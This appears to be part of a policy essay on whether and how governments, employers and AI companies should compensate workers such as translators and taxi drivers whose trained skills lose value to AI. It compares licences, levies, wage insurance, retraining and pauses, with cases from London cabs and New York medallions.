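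The payment did not depend on lost demand. If Anthropic bought one novel second-hand and downloaded another from a pirate site, only the second novelist could claim about $3,000, although the same model now competes with both. A book that took ten years to write earned the same as one that took a month. A copywriter who had never published a book got nothing, even if she had lost all her clients to Claude.

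Alsup rejected the complaint about competition. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, and said that copyright law was not concerned with this kind of displacement. Two days later another judge, Vince Chhabria, disagreed in a case against Meta. He thought a model that floods the market with competing works could do the sort of harm that makes training unlawful, although Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of that harm.

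If other courts follow Chhabria, authors could have a claim based on lost sales as well as on copying. Such a claim would be closer to the complaint that AI destroys the value of a skill than anything British campaigners asked for. But an author would still need a copyrighted book in the training data, and the size of her claim would depend on her lost sales, not the years she spent learning to write.

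## What governments and employers can offer, and whose claim it meets

An author whose book Anthropic downloaded from a pirate site could claim about $3,000, but a translator whose skill has lost its market value usually has no claim against anyone. Governments and employers could still help her, with measures ranging from paying for a course to banning AI translation software. Most of these measures would replace only a small part of her loss.

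Suppose she earned €30,000 a year until her clients began paying her to correct machine drafts, and that she now earns €21,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If she works for another 15 years, she will lose €9,000 a year, or €135,000 altogether. Money she would have received years from now is worth less than money today, because she could invest today's money. Discounting each year's loss at 3% gives

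9,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 107,000 euros.

An AI company might pay her €3,000, once, to train on her translations. The table compares this with other remedies, all in today's money.

| Remedy | Worth to her | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-off licence payment of €3,000 | €3,000 | 3% |
| Insurance that pays half her loss for two years | €8,600 | 8% |
| A levy that pays her €1,500 a year for 15 years | €17,900 | 17% |
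| A five-year pause, after which she loses €9,000 a year | €41,200 | 38% |
| Retraining that cuts her loss to €4,000 a year from the third year | €50,100 | 47% |

The retraining figure ignores the price of the course and the income she gives up while she studies.

Compensating people for lost income would not reward their effort, though. A translator two years from retirement may have 35 years' experience, but losing €9,000 a year would cost her only about €17,000. A new graduate with 40 working years ahead would lose about €208,000. Compensation in proportion to losses would therefore give least to the people who have worked longest for their skills.

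### Who pays and who gets nothing

| Remedy | Complaint it mainly answers | Who pays | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Consent grievance | AI companies | People who own no copyrights |
| Disclosure label | Dislike of the output | Sellers of AI work | Workers whose customers don't care who did the job |
| Task reserved for humans | Job fear, and some of the effort grievance | Customers | Newcomers without the qualification |
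| Levy or fund | Job fear or consent grievance | AI companies, or buyers of devices | Anyone not on the list of recipients |
| Wage insurance and retraining | Job fear | Taxpayers or employers | Many freelancers |
| A say in workplace adoption | Loss of meaning | Employers | Freelancers and job applicants |
| Pause or ban | All of them, while it lasts | People who would have used the technology | Workers whose rivals are abroad |

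Licences mainly help owners of large collections. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from the European think tank Open Future, argues that the largest AI developers make deals with the largest rightsholders and that individual licensing cannot cover most of the content in training sets. A translator's licence fee might also go to her publisher instead, a problem Rijo (2026) describes in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

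On 27 November 2026, Germany proposed that AI companies pay for output that competes directly with human work, instead of for training data (Mills 2026, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*). Collecting societies, which gather royalties for many authors, would pay copyright owners who allow unrestricted training, and owners who refuse would negotiate their own licences. Germany has not settled how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition. This payment would follow lost demand more closely than a training licence does, so it better answers the effort grievance. But a translator of pump manuals would probably get nothing if her clients own the text.

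Labels help skilled workers only if customers will pay more for human work. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and that December New York State passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. But when Raj and colleagues asked readers to give up money, the label made no difference.

Some laws keep a person in the job. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, mainly to protect patients. In London, Uber offers cars that use Wayve's self-driving software, but the law requires a human in them because they have private hire licences. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that nobody has yet used the separate permit for driverless services that Britain created in May. A rule like London's preserves the job but not the use of the skill, since the person in the seat may have little driving to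 do.

A levy can raise a lot of money and still give each person very little. EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence* reports that in October 2026 four leaders of British collecting societies called for a charge of 1% to 3% on the sale value of devices, which they expect to raise £250 million to £300 million a year for creators. The charge concerns private copying rather than AI. If £300 million were shared equally among 200,000 people, each would get £1,500 a year.

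The French AI company Mistral has called for a European levy on AI, and AI companies offered Australia a fund for creative workers, which met resistance (So, 2026, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). An American bill would tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and if AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A translator who took one of these jobs would have an income but no use for her languages. A fund could instead pay people according to their years of training, but none of these proposals seems to do so.

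### Insurance, retraining and a say at work

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay someone loses by moving to a worse-paid job. An American programme for people who lost work to foreign trade used to pay some workers over 50 half of that loss for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. It stopped taking new applicants in 2022. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a costed scheme for workers whom AI displaces.

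Democratic senators introduced a bill in October 2026 to widen unemployment insurance and extend benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, says it also includes support for retraining. The longer benefits would do little for workers whose trade collapses while general unemployment stays low, and they would not help a translator who still has work but earns less from it.

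The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends protecting people who lose a job for any reason. Workers then don't have to prove that AI was the cause, which would be difficult when a client stops calling. Such a scheme treats a translator the same as a clerk with two weeks' training. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent hardship, but it doesn't address the complaint that AI is unfair to people who worked for their skills.

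If it works, retraining could replace more income than any other payment in the example. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared American workers who got into the trade programme with similar workers who did not. The first group earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of that period they were no longer earning more than the others. Retraining can also make the grievance worse, because the translator has to put in more effort to earn what she earned before, and AI may become able to do her new work too.

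Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net through an AI Horizon Fund. In Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the leaders of two large unions, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, praise the bill for bringing workers into decisions about AI. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would go further by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly so that more workers come into contact with a union.

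German employees have some power over new technology through the works councils they elect. The councils have a say over systems that can monitor staff, and they can bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. These powers probably help more with loss of meaning than with pay, because a council may keep the interesting part of a job for people but can't make customers pay more for it. Freelance translators and illustrators have no works council.

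An employer or client could also keep hourly pay the same when AI speeds up the work. For example, a publisher could cut a translator's fee per page only by the share of time that the machine draft saves. If the draft halved her time, the publisher would save half the fee on each page, but she would need to find twice as many pages to fill her week.

Pauses on the use of AI have the widest support among people who have few other remedies to ask for. The App Drivers & Couriers Union asked Andy Burnham, then about to become prime minister, to stop a plan for robotaxis in London, citing safety, congestion and tens of thousands of jobs (Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*). A pause in one country works better for taxis than for translation, because taxi rides have to happen locally, while a publisher can easily send a book abroad to be translated.

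### Does anyone owe her anything?

The best-known case against relief is *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1986), which is about people who lose money when the government changes a law. Kaplow argued that uncertainty about laws is much like uncertainty about markets, where governments normally let people bear the risk because those who expect a rescue take less care. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) compares relief with paying for flood damage, which encourages people to build too much beside rivers.

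The same could happen with careers. Suppose a student would earn €5,000 a year more as a translator than as a nurse if machine translation stopped improving, and €15,000 a year less if it kept improving. If the two outcomes are equally likely, she would earn €5,000 a year less on average as a translator. If the state promises to make up any loss, she would earn €2,500 a year more on average, so she becomes a translator, although the country probably needs another nurse.

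Kaplow's argument against relief may apply even more strongly to AI's effects than to changes in the law. Most people who lose skilled work to AI lose it because customers choose something cheaper, which is the ordinary market risk he uses as his starting point.

One reply is that people can't insure themselves against this risk. Kaplow expects private insurance to cover much of such risk but accepts that this insurance can fail. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, lists two of the reasons Kaplow gives: administrative costs are high, and the people at greatest risk are the keenest to buy. A translator can't spread her risk across many careers the way an investor can spread money across hundreds of companies. So some public insurance could be efficient even if it slightly distorts people's choices.

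When people trained also matters. A promise of relief may draw a student into a declining trade, but it can't change the choice of someone who trained in 1996. A government could therefore limit relief to people who qualified before ChatGPT came out. But Kaplow argues that if a government keeps rescuing people, they will eventually expect it, whatever the government has promised. The government would therefore have to keep to the limit the next time a technology wiped out a skill.

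Kaplow also thinks that gains and losses deserve the same treatment. If a state compensates translators for income they lose to cheap machine translation, it has a similar reason to tax publishers on their windfall. This gives some support to levies on the companies that benefit, although his point was about consistency and he did not recommend a levy.

The philosopher Alexander Brown, in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, gives a reason why the state may owe some people something. He considers an expectation legitimate if a government agency was responsible for a matter and led someone to believe it would act in a certain way. The agency may have done this on purpose, by making a promise, or negligently, by failing to warn people of a change it knew was coming. If it did so inadvertently, the person can expect only a proper procedure, not a particular result.

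Such an expectation does not give anyone a veto. Brown thinks agencies may disappoint people for the public good if they pay adequate compensation.

Kaplow objects that arguments from expectations are circular, because whether people expect compensation depends on whether governments usually provide it. Brown partly escapes this objection because he relies on what an agency did rather than on what people predicted. But on his account, an agency can avoid any obligation by warning everybody that the rules may change.

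His theory offers little to most people who feel AI is unfair to them because they worked for their skills. No agency told illustrators, for example, that drawing would keep paying what it had. The theory fits people the state required to train, such as doctors, court translators and London's taxi drivers.

### Readers and newcomers

Another objection is that protecting a skill raises prices for everyone who needs it. In Germany, a publisher pays about €18.53 a page for a literary translation and might pay €4.63 for post-editing a machine translation, a difference of €4,170 for a 300-page novel. If a law required a human translation and the publisher passed on the whole cost, 3,000 buyers would pay €1.39 more each, and 300 buyers would pay €13.90 more. Few readers would mind the first increase, but the second would probably stop the book from being translated. The rule would therefore do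 most harm to readers of small languages and unusual books.

A rule that reserves translation work for graduates would also burden newcomers. Someone who speaks two languages well can now use AI to compete with a translator who has a degree. The rule would protect the value of the graduate's years of study by requiring the newcomer to study for as long, even if customers don't need that training.

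Defenders of protection can answer that the savings may go to publishers and AI companies instead of readers, and that some skills protect the public. For example, patient safety is a good reason to employ a trained translator to check medicine leaflets. But that reason concerns patients rather than the translator, and it would disappear if a machine became safer than she is. The state would do better to compensate her through levies and wage insurance, which cost money but don't stop the newcomer from working.

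Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, rejects both full compensation and no relief. He thinks policy should give people the time and ability they need to adapt. For the 50-year-old translator, this might mean two years of partial pay and a good course, which together would cost much less than €107,000. A 63-year-old translator may not have time to adapt, so early retirement would be kinder than retraining.

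### The Knowledge

London's taxi drivers are a good test of these theories because the state required their effort. Since 1865 they have had to pass an exam called the Knowledge of London, which requires them to memorise thousands of streets. Transport for London, which licenses them, says that passing took an average of 5.25 years in 2020 and three years in 2025. Satellite navigation can now give any driver a route, and ride-hailing apps let passengers book a driver in minutes.

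In May 2026 there were 15,938 licensed taxi drivers, almost 9,000 fewer than ten years earlier, a fall of more than a third (TaxiPoint's *Is There Light at the End of the Tunnel?* (2026)). The number of private hire vehicles, whose drivers don't have to pass the Knowledge, rose from 62,700 in 2015 to more than 97,000, according to South West Londoner.

On Brown's account, the drivers have no claim over satellite navigation, because no agency decided to allow it. Their claim over ride-hailing is a little stronger, since Transport for London licensed the companies. But the agency has always reserved street hails for taxis, the main privilege drivers got for passing the exam. That privilege lost value because apps made a booked car almost as quick to get as a hailed taxi. A driver who began studying in 2010 would need to show that officials knew of the coming change and failed to warn him. Otherwise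 he could expect at most a proper consultation.

Someone who starts the Knowledge now may have a stronger claim in future. Transport for London is trying to attract new drivers, and applications rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025. The government also needs its consent to permit driverless services in London. If Transport for London encourages people to spend three years studying and then consents to robotaxis without having warned them, it will have done roughly what Brown calls negligence. A warning would be easy to give, though trainees may not need one, since CBS News' *Robotaxis are on the road to London* (2026) and many others have reported on the threat.

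Kaplow would probably say that compensating these drivers would encourage people to memorise streets when a phone can already give directions. That is a good argument against promising relief to new trainees, but not against helping drivers who qualified in 1995.

The Knowledge also raises a problem for the effort grievance. About 66% of trainees drop out, according to a Centre for London figure in Londonist's *More Taxi Drivers Are Taking The Knowledge Again*. A person who studied for three years and gave up may have worked as hard as one who passed, but few people would think the state owes him money because of Uber. This suggests that a claim requires not only effort but also a licence, a job or something else that people had reason to rely on.

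The politicians now considering help for drivers are responding to need rather than years of study. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges Transport for London to seek a fair transition and funding for private hire drivers, who told the committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods. A fund for both private hire and taxi drivers could pay taxi drivers more because they trained longer, but someone would have to explain to a private hire driver with the same mortgage why he was getting less.

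### New York's medallions

New York's taxi owners invested money rather than years of training. They borrowed heavily to buy medallions, the metal plates that served as licences for yellow cabs. A medallion cost about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014, and then ride-hailing made the price collapse.

The city had helped to create the belief that medallions were safe, and it made $855 million by selling them. In 2020 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, said the city had auctioned them at artificially high prices between 2004 and 2017 and had continued to market them after internal reports warned about the prices (Associated Press, 2020). If she was right, then on Brown's account the owners have a much better claim than London's drivers do, because the city controlled the licences, sold them and had warnings about the prices that the buyers didn't have.

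The city first offered up to $29,000 for each driver, which the New York Taxi Workers Alliance rejected as too little to persuade lenders to cut the loans. After protests and a hunger strike, the city, the drivers' union and the largest lender agreed on a better scheme. Lenders cut each loan to $200,000, and the city paid $30,000 of it and guaranteed the rest, which left the driver to repay $170,000 over 25 years. According to *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (Schisgall, 2024), almost 1,800 drivers had shed nearly $400 million of debt by May 2024, or about $220,000 each.

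Drivers still had to pay up to $1,234 a month, according to the City of New York, down from an average of $2,200. Over 25 years that comes to about $370,000, for a licence that Uber drivers don't need. The scheme cost the public about $100 million, less than an eighth of what the city had earned from selling medallions.

Between 250 and 400 drivers got nothing because their lenders refused to take part and the city could not make them. One was Dorothy LeConte, who had driven a taxi for more than 35 years and joined the hunger strike. The scheme also did nothing for a driver who had rented a cab for 35 years and owned no medallion, although he had just as much experience and had lost fares to the same apps.

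Medallions also show how a rule that protects workers can hurt the next generation. The city limited the number of cabs, which made each licence valuable. People who already had one gained, and newcomers had to pay the higher price. *The Transitional Gains Trap*, by the economist Gordon Tullock (1975), describes this pattern. Later owners earn nothing extra from the privilege because they bought it at full price, but they lose what they paid if the government abolishes it. Lorenzo Ponce bought his medallion for $550,000 in 2009 and still owed more than $400,000 in 2024. If a government reserved translation for a fixed number of licensed translators, young translators could end up in the same position.

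### When losers accept a decision

Some people will lose whatever a government decides, and they are more likely to accept the decision if they think the process was fair. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a target for a task. Students who could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target thought the procedure fairest. Those who could speak only afterward still thought the procedure fairer than those who could not speak at all. So people value a hearing partly for its own sake, but they value it more if it might change the decision.

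A fair process seems to matter most to people who do badly out of a decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found this pattern across 45 samples in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, which draws heavily on workplace studies. So if an employer consults its translators before introducing AI, explains its reasons and applies the same rule to everyone, those who lose work will probably resent the employer less.

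Governments should expect less from fair procedures. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments on public decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. Either the procedure or the result could explain how the New York drivers responded. They rejected a plan their union had opposed and accepted one it had negotiated, but the second plan was also worth far more to them.

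It is similarly unclear whether creators objected to the process of the British consultation on copyright or to the policy it proposed. The government announced its preferred option at the start, which gave creators reason to suspect that it had already decided. But they also strongly disliked the option, so a more open process might not have calmed them.

AI users can resist too, and many would see no reason to obey a law that restricted AI to protect trained workers. They might agree that illustrators deserve sympathy and still use AI to make their own birthday invitations. Office workers in the experiments by Reif and colleagues were already reluctant to admit to using AI, and a publisher could easily pass off a corrected machine draft as a human translation. Enforcement would require a great deal of checking and would fall mostly on people who use the tools openly.

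A rule can also look like a privilege if only the profession helped to write it. Screenwriters, taxi owners and record companies have organisations that ministers can consult, but a teenager who wants to translate novels without a degree does not, nor does a person who can't hold a pencil and makes pictures with Midjourney. Ministers would have to seek out such people before deciding, which would slow the process and probably leave the profession with less.

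It would also help to give reasons that apply to people outside the profession. The public ratings collected by Friis and Riley suggest that few Americans will defend a job merely because it takes years to learn. Passengers may care more about the problems raised by the London Assembly's committee, which noted that the driverless cars on trial in London can't carry wheelchairs and have nobody to help an older person get in. London's black cabs can carry wheelchairs, so a rule requiring accessible cars would protect some taxi drivers for a reason unrelated to their years of study, until an operator built a driverless car that met it.
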